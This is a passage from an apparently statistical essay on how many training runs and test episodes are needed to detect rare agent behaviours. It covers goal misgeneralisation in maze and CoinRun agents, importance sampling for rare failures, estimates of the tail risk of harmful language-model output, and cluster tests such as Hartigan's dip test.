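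If one recipe produces no sightings, the ratio of the two observed frequencies is zero or infinite, so the usual confidence interval for the ratio can't be calculated. *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* points out that the data can still be informative. In a drug trial, for instance, no side effects in one group and a moderate number in the other would be clear evidence of a difference. Fisher's exact test can handle such counts. It calculates how often randomly dividing the runs into two groups would produce a split at least as extreme if the recipe made no difference. With 100 runs per recipe, zero sightings against five gives a p-value of 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and zero against six gives 0.029.

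Most advice on how many seeds to use concerns average performance. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, show how easily small groups mislead. They trained two groups of agents to make a simulated creature run, using the same algorithm for both and five different seeds for each. A standard test of the difference in average reward gave a p-value of 0.031, which would usually count as evidence that the groups used different algorithms and that one was better.

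They then compared two real variants of the algorithm. The average rewards in the first five runs of each were 3,523 and 4,905, but the p-value was 0.1. They calculated from the spread of the scores that a test with five seeds would miss a true difference of that size 51% of the time, and a test with ten seeds would miss it 19% of the time. They ran ten seeds of each variant and got a p-value of 0.0037.

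A pilot study of five runs can also lead researchers to choose too few seeds, because so few runs give an unreliable estimate of the standard deviation. In one example from Colas and colleagues, a study that needs 17 seeds per algorithm appears to need only seven when the pilot underestimates the standard deviation by 40%. They recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot.

Ten or twenty seeds may be enough to compare averages, but a rare behaviour barely changes an average. Suppose every agent from one recipe scores 10, while 1 in 500 agents from another scores 0 and the rest score 10. The averages are 10 and 9.98. A sample of ten agents from the second recipe would all score 10 about 98% of the time, and the two recipes would look identical.

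### What three, five or eight seeds can detect

Recent work on preventing goal misgeneralisation still uses few seeds for each setting. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* trained agents to steer a mouse to cheese in a maze. In nearly all training levels the cheese was in the top-left corner, so an agent could do well by always heading there. The paper varied the share of training levels with the cheese elsewhere and tested whether agents learned to go to the cheese wherever it was.

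The standard method draws levels at random from a fixed mixture. The alternatives use regret, the difference between the reward an agent earns in a level and the reward the best possible agent would earn. A second program, the adversary, picks levels where regret seems high. If the agent runs to an empty corner, its regret is large, so the adversary gives it more levels of that kind to practise on. With the standard method, agents kept going to the corner until about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods corrected this behaviour when the share was 1%, and some did so with even less.

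The researchers used eight seeds for each setting in this maze. They used three in a second maze, where the misleading clue was a dish that usually held the cheese, and five in a game with keys and chests.

| Seeds | Lowest frequency with a 95% chance of a sighting | Chance of seeing a 10% behaviour | Chance of seeing a 1-in-500 behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 27% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 45% | 41% | 1.0% |
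| 8 | 31% | 57% | 1.6% |

Even if all eight agents trained with a regret-based method follow the cheese, the method could still produce an agent that goes to the corner in up to 31% of runs. Eight seeds can support the claim that one method usually works better than another, but not the claim that a method reliably prevents the failure.

Detecting a large difference between methods doesn't take many seeds. If all eight agents from one method fail and all eight from another succeed, Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.0002. With three agents per method, the same perfect split gives 0.1. The study compares average rewards, which provide more information than counts, and the same trend appears across several methods and mixtures of levels. Its main conclusion is therefore more convincing than any single comparison with three seeds would be. However, the shaded bands on its graphs cover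 only one standard error on each side of the average, and with three seeds a 95% interval is more than four times as wide.

The study also proves that an agent that nearly minimises its worst-case regret must perform nearly optimally under any mixture of levels. The theorem covers agents that achieve this objective, but a training run may not achieve it, and the regret-based methods did fail in some settings. The matching theorem for the standard objective proves that an agent with the wrong goal can be nearly optimal in training, but it doesn't give the probability that a run will produce such an agent.

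In the two cheese mazes, a run with a regret-based method took about 80 minutes on one GPU. Training 299 agents with one method and one mixture of levels would therefore take about 400 GPU-hours, a third of the 1,200 that the main experiments used. That many runs would give a 95% chance of catching a failure that affects 1% of runs, but would leave much less computing for comparing methods and mixtures, which was the purpose of the study.

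### When the assumptions fail

All of these calculations assume that the runs are independent. Brown and Young's 96 two-stage maze agents were not, because groups of eight started from the same first-stage agent. If related runs come in groups of m and their outcomes have correlation ρ, then n runs give about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With groups of eight and a correlation of 0.5, 96 agents are worth about 21. If each group always shares a behaviour, they are worth only 12. The observed share can still be a fair estimate, but an interval calculated for 96 independent runs would be too narrow.

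Runs can also share randomness by accident. A programmer might change the seed for the initial weights but leave the seed for the training levels fixed, so that every agent meets the same mazes in the same order. The estimate then applies only to that sequence of mazes, and the behaviour could be more or less common with a different one. A large batch of jobs may also use the same seed twice, so it helps to check for duplicates.

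The training recipe also has to stay the same across runs. If a software update halfway through 512 runs lowers the frequency from 2% to zero, the pooled estimate will be around 1%, which is wrong for both versions. Leaving out runs that crash or fail to learn can also bias the estimate, because it then covers only the runs that finished successfully. If the behaviour caused 12 of 512 runs to crash, it occurred in at least 2.3% of them, even if none of the other 500 runs show it.

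Researchers also need to define the behaviour before they look at the results. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found Agent-439 by searching their data for anything unusual, so the interval of 0.005% to 1.08% is only a rough guide to how often its preference occurs. The calculations assume that the tests label every agent correctly, and when a behaviour is rare, a few false positives can outnumber the real cases.

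The number of runs must not depend on the results, unless the analysis allows for it. A researcher might keep training agents until one shows the behaviour, then stop at run N and report a frequency of 1/N. The average of this estimate over many such studies is

−p ln p / (1 − p)

If a study stops at the first run that shows the behaviour and reports one divided by the number of runs, its estimate will be too high on average. For a true frequency of 1 in 500, the average estimate is about 1.25%, more than six times too high. Half of all such studies would stop by run 347. Some find the behaviour early by luck and report a very high frequency, and those that take longer can't report an estimate low enough to balance them.

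Stopping early also changes the interval. If a researcher stops training at the first sighting, and it comes at run 512, the exact 95% interval is 0.005% to 0.72%. If the researcher had planned 512 runs from the start and seen the behaviour once, it would be 0.005% to 1.08%. A related mistake is to compare two recipes, add a few seeds whenever the difference isn't significant, and test again. Each test adds another chance of a false alarm, so the overall risk of one rises above 5%.

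The simplest remedy is to choose the number of runs in advance and finish them all. A laboratory that has no idea how rare the behaviour is can instead stop once the behaviour has appeared in r runs, where r is chosen in advance and is at least two. If the last appearance comes at run N, (r − 1)/(N − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the frequency. With r = 10 and a behaviour that occurs in 1 in 500 runs, training would stop after about 5,000 runs on average.

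## Why more test episodes do not replace more training runs

Testing a trained agent takes far less computing than training another one. In the simplified maze, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained each of their first 100 agents for 10 million steps, while a test episode with a competent agent takes about four steps. A laboratory might therefore train five agents and test each two million times. It would learn almost exactly how those five agents behave but still know little about the agents that other seeds would produce.

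### Runs and episodes in one formula

Chance affects a measured frequency in two stages. The seed determines which agent a run produces. The test levels and the agent's random moves then determine what happens in each episode. Suppose a researcher trains n agents by one recipe, tests each on m episodes, and averages all the results. If every agent gets its own random levels, the variance of that average is

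σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nm)

Here σ_b² is the between-run variance, which measures how much the agents' true preferences differ, and σ_w² is the within-run variance, which measures how much one agent's choices vary from episode to episode. More test episodes reduce only the within-run part, so the total can't fall below σ_b²/n however large m becomes.

Suppose agents reach the gem first in 50% of episodes on average, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points between agents. The outcome of a single episode from a randomly chosen agent has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Differences between agents account for 0.3² = 0.09, which leaves 0.16 for variation between episodes of the same agent.

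| Agents | Episodes per agent | Total episodes | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 13.4 points |
| 5 | 2,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 13.4 points |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.0 points |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 3.0 points |

With five agents, going from 5,000 to ten million test episodes makes no visible difference to the precision of the average. Testing 100 agents on 1,000 episodes each gives a much more precise average, and even testing 100 agents on one episode each is more precise than running ten million episodes with five agents.

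This isn't a comparison of equal budgets, because 100 agents take much more computing to train. Five agents with two million test episodes each take about 90 million steps, 50 million for training and 40 million for testing. For almost the same number of steps, the laboratory could train nine agents and test each on 2,000 episodes, which would lower the standard error to 10 points. In general, if a run costs c_r and an episode costs c_e, the most precise average for a given budget comes from testing each agent on

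m = (σ_w/σ_b) √(c_r/c_e)

episodes. In this example that is about 2,100, so the 1,000 levels in the maze study were a sensible choice.

The formula doesn't fully fit the maze study, because every agent in a group faced the same levels. Sharing levels adds an error that training more agents doesn't reduce. If the gem happens to be closer than the line in most of the 1,000 levels, every agent's measured preference for the gem goes up. In the example, the standard error from this source is at most about 1.3 points, and testing on more levels would lower it.

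A more serious mistake is to treat all ten million episodes from five agents as independent. The standard error would then be 0.016 points, about 850 times too small. *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this by training each main method with ten seeds, averaging the episodes within each run, and then measuring the variation across the ten runs. It also warns that an average over several late checkpoints (saved copies of one agent) is not an estimate from independent seeds.

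The number of training seeds an experiment needs depends on how much results vary between seeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning in the later stages of training a model, gives a standard deviation of about 0.05 between seeds. With that much variation, detecting a five-point improvement takes 16 seeds per configuration, and detecting a two-point improvement takes about 99. The guide warns that the answer would be meaningless if the calculation used the variation within one run or one evaluation instead.

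A few runs may also give a false impression of how much runs differ. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, used 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. On two tasks, the confidence interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to produce similar results and the next 17 produced different ones. Testing the first three agents for longer would have made their similar results look more convincing without revealing how much other runs differed.

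Another option is to reduce the variance between runs. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) combined three changes that stabilize training and tested them on five simulated control tasks with 40 seeds. The standard deviation across runs, averaged over the tasks, fell from 181 to 82, while the average reward rose from 405 to 594. With less variation, fewer runs give the same precision. But the changes produce a different training method, so the results don't show how often the original method produced its worst agents.

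### Labelling each agent

Before counting the agents that have a behaviour, a researcher has to decide which ones have it, and extra episodes help with that. In a test of ten episodes, an agent with no preference has a 5.5% chance of choosing the gem at least eight times, which would make it look like a gem-seeker. With 1,000 levels, the standard error of an agent's measured preference is at most about 1.6 percentage points, so an agent with no preference would practically never choose the gem in 80% of them.

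Short tests can also make agents look more different than they are. The variance of the agents' measured preferences is σ_b² + σ_w²/m, so within-run noise adds to the apparent differences between seeds. Clary and colleagues found that in the Atari game Seaquest, all ten seeds of the ACKTR algorithm produced agents with similar ranges of scores. A researcher who sampled only a few games from each agent could have concluded that the seeds differed, when the variation came from each agent's own games.

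Labelling an agent also requires a cut-off, such as the maze study's 80%, which allows for accidental contact with the other object. Agents close to the cut-off are the hardest to label. With 1,000 levels, an agent whose true preference is 78% has about a 7% chance of scoring 80% or more, compared with well under 0.1% for an agent at 75%.

A cut-off therefore works best in a gap with few agents. If the agents form two clusters, one near 10% and the other near 90%, any cut-off between 30% and 70% gives nearly the same labels. If preferences cover the whole scale, moving the cut-off changes the frequency, and more episodes won't show where the cut-off should go. In that case, researchers can report the frequency at several cut-offs. Choosing the cut-off with a separate pilot group also helps, because the agents being counted then don't influence it.

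More episodes can't correct a cut-off that measures the wrong thing. The 80% cut-off allows for a fixed amount of accidental contact with the other object, but agents that take different routes may touch it more or less often. Mean episode length is a similarly weak measure of capability, because an agent that gets stuck in a minority of levels can look incapable however many levels it is tested on.

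### False alarms

Labelling errors that hardly affect the measured rate of a common behaviour can outnumber the true cases of a rare one. Suppose 0.2% of agents have a behaviour, and the test detects all of them but also mislabels 0.5% of the other agents. A short test could easily have this error rate, since an agent with no preference has a 0.6% chance of choosing the gem in at least 16 of 20 episodes, which would meet an 80% cut-off.

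Among 10,000 agents, 20 have the behaviour. The test flags all 20, along with about 50 agents that don't have it. Only 29% of the flagged agents therefore have the behaviour, and the measured frequency is 0.7%, three and a half times the true 0.2%.

If p is the true frequency, s the share of real cases that the test detects, and f the share of ordinary agents that it mislabels, the share of flagged agents that are real is

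ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

When half the agents have the behaviour, 99.5% of the agents that the same test flags do have it. Once the behaviour is rarer than the labelling error, most flagged agents are false alarms.

A researcher who knows the error rates can correct the measured frequency q with

p = (q − f)/(s − f)

In the example, this correction recovers the true frequency of 0.2%. But if the researcher believes f is 0.6% when it is really 0.5%, the corrected estimate drops to 0.1%. Measuring f precisely enough would take tens of thousands of agents known to be ordinary, so the correction is of little use for rare behaviours.

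It is better to test the flagged agents again on fresh levels. Giving each of the 70 agents another 1,000 levels would take about 280,000 steps if they were all competent, less than 3% of one training run. Even if the second test were only as accurate as the first, it would mislabel only 0.5% of the 50 ordinary agents. All 20 real cases would remain, probably with no false alarms.

The levels must be new, because some agents crossed the cut-off only through luck with the original levels. Clary and colleagues describe the same problem in choosing the best of several agents. The agent with the highest score has often been lucky, so its score overstates its ability. Among other corrections, they suggest collecting new scores for the chosen agent.

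Retesting removes only errors due to chance. If an ordinary agent goes to the gem because it can't see the line, it will do so on fresh levels too, and the researcher needs a different test, such as one with a line of another colour. Retesting flagged agents also doesn't recover real cases that the original test missed. If each test detects 90% of real cases and the errors are independent, both tests will flag only 81% of them. Retesting the agents just below the cut-off would help to find the rest.

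### Counting episodes in CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues give an early example of a frequency counted over episodes. They used CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the agent starts on the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In the basic training levels, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and continued to the end.

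They then trained a series of agents, varying how often the coin appeared in a random place during training. In levels with randomly placed coins, they counted how often an agent missed the coin but reached the end, which is goal misgeneralisation. In the training levels, they counted how often an agent died or got stuck, which is a capability failure. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and doing so in more levels reduced it further.

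An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it sometimes, so the researchers also measured how often agents would reach an invisible coin. Even when the coin was always at the end of the level in training, agents missed it less often than this baseline predicts, so the coin seems to have had some influence. But the share of episodes in which agents missed the coin can't show whether every agent was slightly drawn to it or a few agents sought it while the rest ignored it.

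The effect of the 2% is ambiguous in the same way. If goal misgeneralisation falls by half, each agent may be missing the coin half as often, or half as many agents may have learned the wrong goal. Someone who plans to deploy a single agent would want to know which. Finding out would require training many agents for each setting. Each run took about 30 GPU-hours, so 100 agents for a single setting would take about 3,000.

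In another test, they let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level, to find out whether it had learned to stop at the wall or just to keep moving right. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on how often this agent would stop is about 2.6%. The limit doesn't apply to agents from other seeds, one of which might stop at the wall every time.

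### Estimating rare failures of one agent

When only one agent matters, for instance because a company has already chosen the one it will deploy, more episodes are the right kind of evidence. But ordinary testing takes too long if failures are very rare. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied this problem in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, using a simulated humanoid that had to stand without falling. The median agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so testers would need more than 300,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall. That is more episodes than the agent needed for training.

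Their solution is to test dangerous situations more often and then correct for the extra tests. Suppose the humanoid starts in an awkward pose in 1% of episodes, falls in 1 out of 1,000 of those, and never falls otherwise. It falls once in 100,000 episodes on average. If a researcher runs 100,000 tests and starts half of them in awkward poses, the humanoid will fall about 50 times. Awkward poses are now 50 times as common as usual, so each fall counts as 1/50 of a fall. The estimate is still one fall in 100,000 episodes, but it is based on about 50 observed falls instead of one.

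This method is called importance sampling. If P(x) is the usual probability of starting situation x, Q(x) is its probability in the test, and c is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from n tests is

(1/n) Σ [P(xₜ)/Q(xₜ)] cₜ

It is difficult to find the dangerous situations without first seeing many failures. Uesato and colleagues used data from earlier in training, when the agent was weaker and fell more often. They trained a neural network on these data to predict the probability of a fall, f(x), from the starting pose. They then drew poses at random, accepted each with a probability based on f(x), and weighted the results to correct for the uneven sampling. They prove that using the square root of the true failure probability as the acceptance rule minimises the variance of the estimate.

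Finding a fall took a median of 33 episodes, compared with 110,000 for random testing. Estimating the probability of a fall to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000. In a driving simulator, where a failure meant hitting a wall, the same precision took 750 episodes instead of 11,000.

The method assumes that weaker versions of the agent fail in similar ways to the final version. If the predictor wrongly rates a dangerous pose as safe, the researchers will rarely test it and often underestimate the risk. They suggest running ordinary random tests as well, which at most doubles the amount of testing and gives a reliable estimate if failures are common enough.

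### Rare outputs of a language model

A language model usually picks each token at random from a probability distribution, so it can answer a question safely thousands of times and then give a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured this in Llama-3.1-8B with 313 harmful requests. When the model always picked the most probable token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When 10,000 answers were sampled for each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

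They then used importance sampling to estimate such probabilities from fewer answers. They made an unsafe version of each model by adding a vector to its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They sampled answers from a blend of the unsafe and original models, and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the blend. A harmful answer that the blend is 200 times as likely as the original model to produce therefore counts as 1/200.

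The method's estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The match is hard to verify for probabilities this low, because 10,000 ordinary samples would contain only one such answer on average. The method also requires access to the model's weights and relies on a second model to classify answers as harmful. A misclassified answer can distort the estimate of a rare event, just as a mislabelled agent can.

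Each estimate applies to one wording of a request. When Angell and colleagues rephrased the requests without trying to trick the model, the probability of harm sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from about 1 in a million to 19%. Questions are therefore another level of sampling, since each model can be asked many questions and can give many answers to each one.

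Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, dealt with that layer by fixing a distribution of inputs and making the model's choice of token deterministic. They estimated output probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, using only 65,536 calls to the model for each estimate. With that many calls, ordinary sampling would almost always find no examples of the output. They compared importance sampling with a method that fits a distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolates to the rare output without finding an example of it. Both methods beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling generally did better than extrapolation.

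Jones and colleagues also extrapolate, but from the queries most likely to produce a bad output. They estimate that probability for every query in a test set, take the ten highest values, and fit a line to them on a transformed scale. In their model, −ln Q(n) follows a power law in n, where Q(n) is the probability of a bad output that one query in n exceeds. Suppose one query in 100 has at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing a bad output, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. The power of ten has shrunk in size by a third, from −6 to −4, so it should shrink by another third each time n grows tenfold. One query in 10,000 should then have at least a 0.2% chance, and one in 100,000 at least a 1.7% chance.

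Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast probability for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities. For multiple-choice questions about behaviour such as power-seeking, the average error in the worst-query probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for simpler methods. Because each forecast depends on ten values, a slightly different test set can change it considerably.

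In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) find rare behaviours in stages. They measure how severe each response is, for example by its length, and keep the prompts with the most severe responses. They then vary those prompts, keep the variations whose responses are still severe enough, and repeat with a stricter threshold. If 10% of the prompts tested at each of three stages pass, the overall probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. The method took as few as 200 evaluations and works without access to the model's weights. The prompts come from an artificial distribution, so the researchers caution that the results don't estimate how often the behaviour would occur in real use.

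### Why these methods are hard to apply to seeds

All of these methods estimate the within-agent frequency q(w), the probability that an agent with weights w shows the behaviour in an episode or an output. The across-run frequency is the probability that a new training run produces weights for which q(w) is above the cut-off. Even a perfect measurement of q(w) for one agent provides only one sample of what the training recipe produces.

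Importance sampling over the training runs themselves would be useful, but it requires a way to predict which seeds are likely to produce strange agents, so that researchers can train mostly from those seeds and weight the results. A seed number gives no usable information about the agent it will produce, unlike a humanoid's starting pose, which helps predict whether it will fall.

The initial weights might be more informative. In the two-weight model of lines and gems, the initial difference between the weights determines which object scores higher. A researcher could sample large differences and then weight the results to correct for this. In a deep network, changing one bit of one initial weight can change the trained network's predictions, so predicting the outcome may be as hard as training the agent. If the predictor is no better than guessing, the weighting saves no runs and can make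 the estimate noisier.

The staged method has the same problem. If a prompt produces an overlong response, a slightly changed version will often produce one too, but a small change to the initial weights of Agent-439, the maze agent with the unusual preference for a white gem, could well produce an ordinary agent.

Stopping some runs early may let researchers cover more seeds with the same compute. Suppose a researcher could tell, after 10% of training, that all the agents with a rare behaviour would come from a particular fifth of the runs. Stopping the others would reduce the average compute per seed to 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.28 of a full run, so the same compute would cover about 3.6 times as many seeds. To guard against wrong predictions, the researcher could continue a small random share of the other runs and give them more weight in the estimate.

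Ramanauskas and Şimşek ask whether researchers should look for early signs of outlier behaviour in large models. Such signs would make this approach possible, but researchers would need examples to learn to recognise them, and getting ten examples of a behaviour that develops in 1 in 500 runs would take about 5,000 runs. Uesato and colleagues overcame a similar shortage by using weaker agents that failed more often. Researchers could similarly use a related training recipe that produces the behaviour more often, but this would help only if the same early signs appeared under both recipes.

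Extrapolation doesn't require choosing seeds, so it may be easier to transfer. A researcher could measure the preferences of 512 agents, fit a curve to the most extreme preferences, and forecast the most extreme one among 5,000 agents. The forecast assumes that the rarest agents are more extreme versions of the others. If they instead form a separate cluster, as the transformers that learned the wrong grammar rule did, the preferences of ordinary agents may not reveal the cluster.

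## How to tell an outlier from a typical run

An outlier is a run that behaves very differently from nearly all other runs of the same recipe, so a researcher has to know how the other runs behave to recognise one. A few runs are a poor guide to this, because they can make one recipe look like two different recipes or hide one of a recipe's two common outcomes.

### What a few runs can mislead about

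Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, ran one algorithm ten times on HalfCheetah, a task in which a simulated two-legged creature learns to run, changing only the seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and plotted each group's average reward during training. The two curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test averaged over all of training gave a p-value of 0.0016.

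There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so this demonstration shows that a misleading split can happen, but not how often. The Flowers Team, Colas and colleagues' research group, measured this in a blog post. They repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 runs of one algorithm and recorded how often a statistical test found a difference between them. The tests should have given a false positive 5% of the time. With five runs per group, the rate was about 10% for a test that resamples the data and slightly above 5% for Welch's t-test, a standard way to compare two averages. The team suspects the t-test's excess comes from the shape of the data, because a histogram of the runs seemed to have two peaks.

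When a recipe's runs fall into two clusters, the average of a small group is unreliable. Suppose half of the runs score high and half score low. If a researcher trains two groups of five runs, there is an 11% chance that one group contains at least three more high scorers than the other. In that case, the groups' averages will differ by at least 60% of the distance between the clusters, even though both groups used the same recipe.

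A small group of runs can agree by chance. Suppose 30% of runs produce an agent with some behaviour. Three runs all lack it with probability 0.7³, or 34.3%, and all show it with probability 0.3³, or 2.7%. Three runs agree 37% of the time, so their agreement doesn't show that the training recipe determines the outcome.

| Share of runs with the behaviour | Chance that 3 runs all agree | 5 runs | 10 runs |
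|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 37% | 17% | 3% |
| 10% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 0.2% (1 in 500) | 99.4% | 99.0% | 98.0% |

Some researchers make the problem worse by choosing which runs to report. Henderson and colleagues found papers that averaged only the best few of several runs. This removes the failed runs, which someone studying rare failures most needs to see.

### Plotting every run

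The simplest way to describe a population of runs is to plot every run. Ramanauskas and Şimşek drew one dot per agent, with preference on one axis and mean episode length on the other. Such a plot can reveal an agent with an unusual combination of two ordinary values. For example, many maze agents get lost in a given test and many prefer the unexpected object, but an agent that prefers the unexpected object without getting lost may be the only one in its part of the plot.

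An average can hide large differences between seeds. In the grammar experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the average accuracy across 80 seeds rose from near zero to about 80% once a tenth of the training sentences encouraged the correct rule. The histogram shows that some models scored between 80% and 100%, while others were still near zero. A reader who saw only the averages might wrongly conclude that every model had mostly learned the rule.

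Whether a run looks like an outlier also depends on the measurement. Zhao and colleagues also took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights, and trained it further from 80 seeds. When 5% of the new training data came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, most of the models scored close to 0% on the exam, so their accuracy looked almost uniform, but their loss on the same questions fell into clusters. Their loss on the general training data formed one smooth peak across the 80 seeds, so a researcher who monitored only that loss would not have seen that the models differed.

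Different behaviours can also earn the same score. Henderson and colleagues describe a simulated swimmer that can earn a reward of about 130 by curling up and flailing. Its learning curve looks like successful training, and they recommend showing videos of the trained agent as well as its score.

Once clusters are visible, a useful summary gives the share of runs in each and the typical behaviour within it. In their addition task, Zhao and colleagues counted a run as successful if its accuracy was above 20%, then reported the share of successful runs and their average accuracy. The share needs a confidence interval. If 24 of 80 runs fall in the lower cluster, the estimate is 30%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 21% to 41%.

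### Testing for two clusters

People see clusters easily, including chance bumps in a histogram. A common check is Hartigan's dip test, from Hartigan and Hartigan's *The Dip Test of Unimodality* (1985). It uses the cumulative curve F(x), which is the share of runs with a value of at most x. If the values have a single peak, the curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. If they form two clusters, the curve climbs, levels off in the gap, and climbs again. The dip measures how far the observed curve is from the nearest curve with a single peak:

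D = min over G of [max over x of |F(x) − G(x)|]

Here G can be the cumulative curve of any single-peaked distribution. The largest possible dip is 0.25, which occurs when half the runs have one value and the other half have another.

To get a p-value, a computer draws many samples of the same size as the observed one from a uniform distribution, in which all values in a range are equally likely, and calculates the dip of each. The p-value is the share of these dips at least as large as the observed dip. Hartigan and Hartigan chose the uniform distribution because, in large samples, it is the single-peaked distribution hardest to tell from one with several peaks. *Hartigan's Dip Test Statistic for Unimodality* (Maechler and Ringach, 2025) provides software with a table built from about a million simulated samples of each size.

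Zhao and colleagues applied the test to their 80 language models after raising the share of exam questions in the training data to 10%. The p-value for the exam loss was below 0.001, which is strong evidence that its distribution has more than one peak.

A high p-value is much weaker evidence, because the test often misses real clusters. In Maechler and Ringach's example, two groups of 50 points have centres three standard deviations apart, yet the result is usually not significant. *Analyzing the fine structure of distributions* reports that even with 31,000 points, the test reliably detected two equal bell-shaped clusters only when their centres were about 2.4 standard deviations apart. *Macros to Conduct Tests of Multimodality in SAS* (2018) notes that an alternative, Silverman's test, detects more real clusters in moderate to large samples. *Good things peak in pairs* recommends using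 the dip test alongside another measure of bimodality, and inspecting the distribution by eye if they disagree.

The dip test has the opposite fault in very large samples, where even a trivial irregularity becomes significant, as Di Martino, Cinelli and Cerqueti (2025) point out in *Z-Dip*. They propose a score that subtracts the average dip of uniform samples of the same size from the observed dip, then divides by the standard deviation of those uniform samples' dips. The cut-off for significance is then about the same for all sample sizes, but they also show that the score grows with the square root of the sample size when the clusters are real. The same two clusters would score more than twice as high with 512 agents as with 100, so the score depends on the number of agents as well as on how separate the clusters are.

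A researcher who tests many measurements also needs a stricter threshold, because each test adds a chance of a false alarm. With 22 measurements, dividing 5% by 22 gives a threshold of about 0.23% for each. *Feature Selection For High-Dimensional Clustering* (2014) also divides by the number of data points, which makes the threshold even stricter.

The dip test can't detect a lone outlier. If a small share p of runs sits far from a tight main group, the dip is only about p/2. One outlier among 512 agents gives a dip of about 0.001, but a significant result at that sample size requires roughly 0.02. An isolated cluster would need around 20 agents to reach that threshold.

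### Summaries that discard the extremes

Researchers who compare algorithms usually want to prevent an outlier from deciding the result. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) studied this problem by training each of five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games. They then repeatedly drew smaller groups from those runs to see how much the usual published summary, the median score across games, would vary. The median needed 50 to 100 runs to become reliable, although many researchers believed 20 or 30 were enough.

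"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest quarter and the highest quarter of runs and averages the rest. Suppose eight runs score 0, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11, 12 and 90. Their ordinary mean is 19, although seven of the eight scored 12 or less. Dropping the two lowest and two highest leaves 10, 10, 10 and 11, whose mean is 10.25. The median resists outliers even better, but it ignores the size of most scores, so it takes more runs to detect the same improvement.

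Agarwal and colleagues add a bootstrap interval to show the uncertainty. They draw a new group of the same size from the existing runs, allowing the same run to appear more than once, and calculate its interquartile mean. They repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. When there are several tasks, they draw separately within each task, so every task keeps its original number of runs.

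In Agarwal and colleagues' Atari tests, these intervals worked well with as few as ten runs per game but were too narrow with three. The Flowers Team recommends at least 20 runs for its bootstrap test. The advice differs partly because the Flowers Team compared runs on one task, while Agarwal and colleagues pooled runs across 26 games and so had far more data.

The interquartile mean is a sensible way to compare how well two algorithms usually perform, and one lucky run has little effect on it. Agarwal and colleagues show how much such luck can matter with two algorithms, CURL and DER. CURL's published result was based on maximum scores. When they scored DER the same way, its result was far above CURL's published one.

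For rare behaviour, however, the runs that the interquartile mean discards are the ones of interest. If 25 of 100 agents fail completely and score 0 while the other 75 score 10, the mean is 7.5 but the interquartile mean is 10, the same as for a recipe that never fails. A single failure among 512 agents would not affect the interquartile mean either.

The bootstrap interval has a related weakness because it can only resample observed outcomes. If no run shows a behaviour, no resampled group will show it either, and the interval is 0% to 0%. If one run in 512 shows it, the bootstrap interval goes from 0% to about 0.6%, whereas the exact interval goes up to 1.08%.

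Another of their recommendations suits both purposes better. A performance profile shows, for every score τ, the share of runs that score above τ:

F̂(τ) = (number of runs with a score above τ) / (number of runs)

For several tasks, Agarwal and colleagues average this share over the tasks. One extreme run can move the curve by only one run's share, which they count as an advantage because no outlier can dominate. The run still appears as a small step at one end of the curve, but with 512 runs the step is only 0.2 percentage points high, so a reader would have to magnify the curve or see the individual results to notice it. Agarwal and colleagues urge researchers to publish the results of every run, which lets others look for outliers that the original study had no reason to examine.

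### How many outliers appear by chance

A common rule flags any value more than three standard deviations from the average. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had 22 measurements for each of 512 agents, or 11,264 in total. In a normal distribution, 0.27% of values lie beyond three standard deviations, so the rule would flag about 30 of these measurements even if no agent were unusual. If the measurements were independent, the flags would fall on almost 30 different agents. Keeping the chance of any false flag at 5% would require a cut-off of about 4.6 standard deviations.

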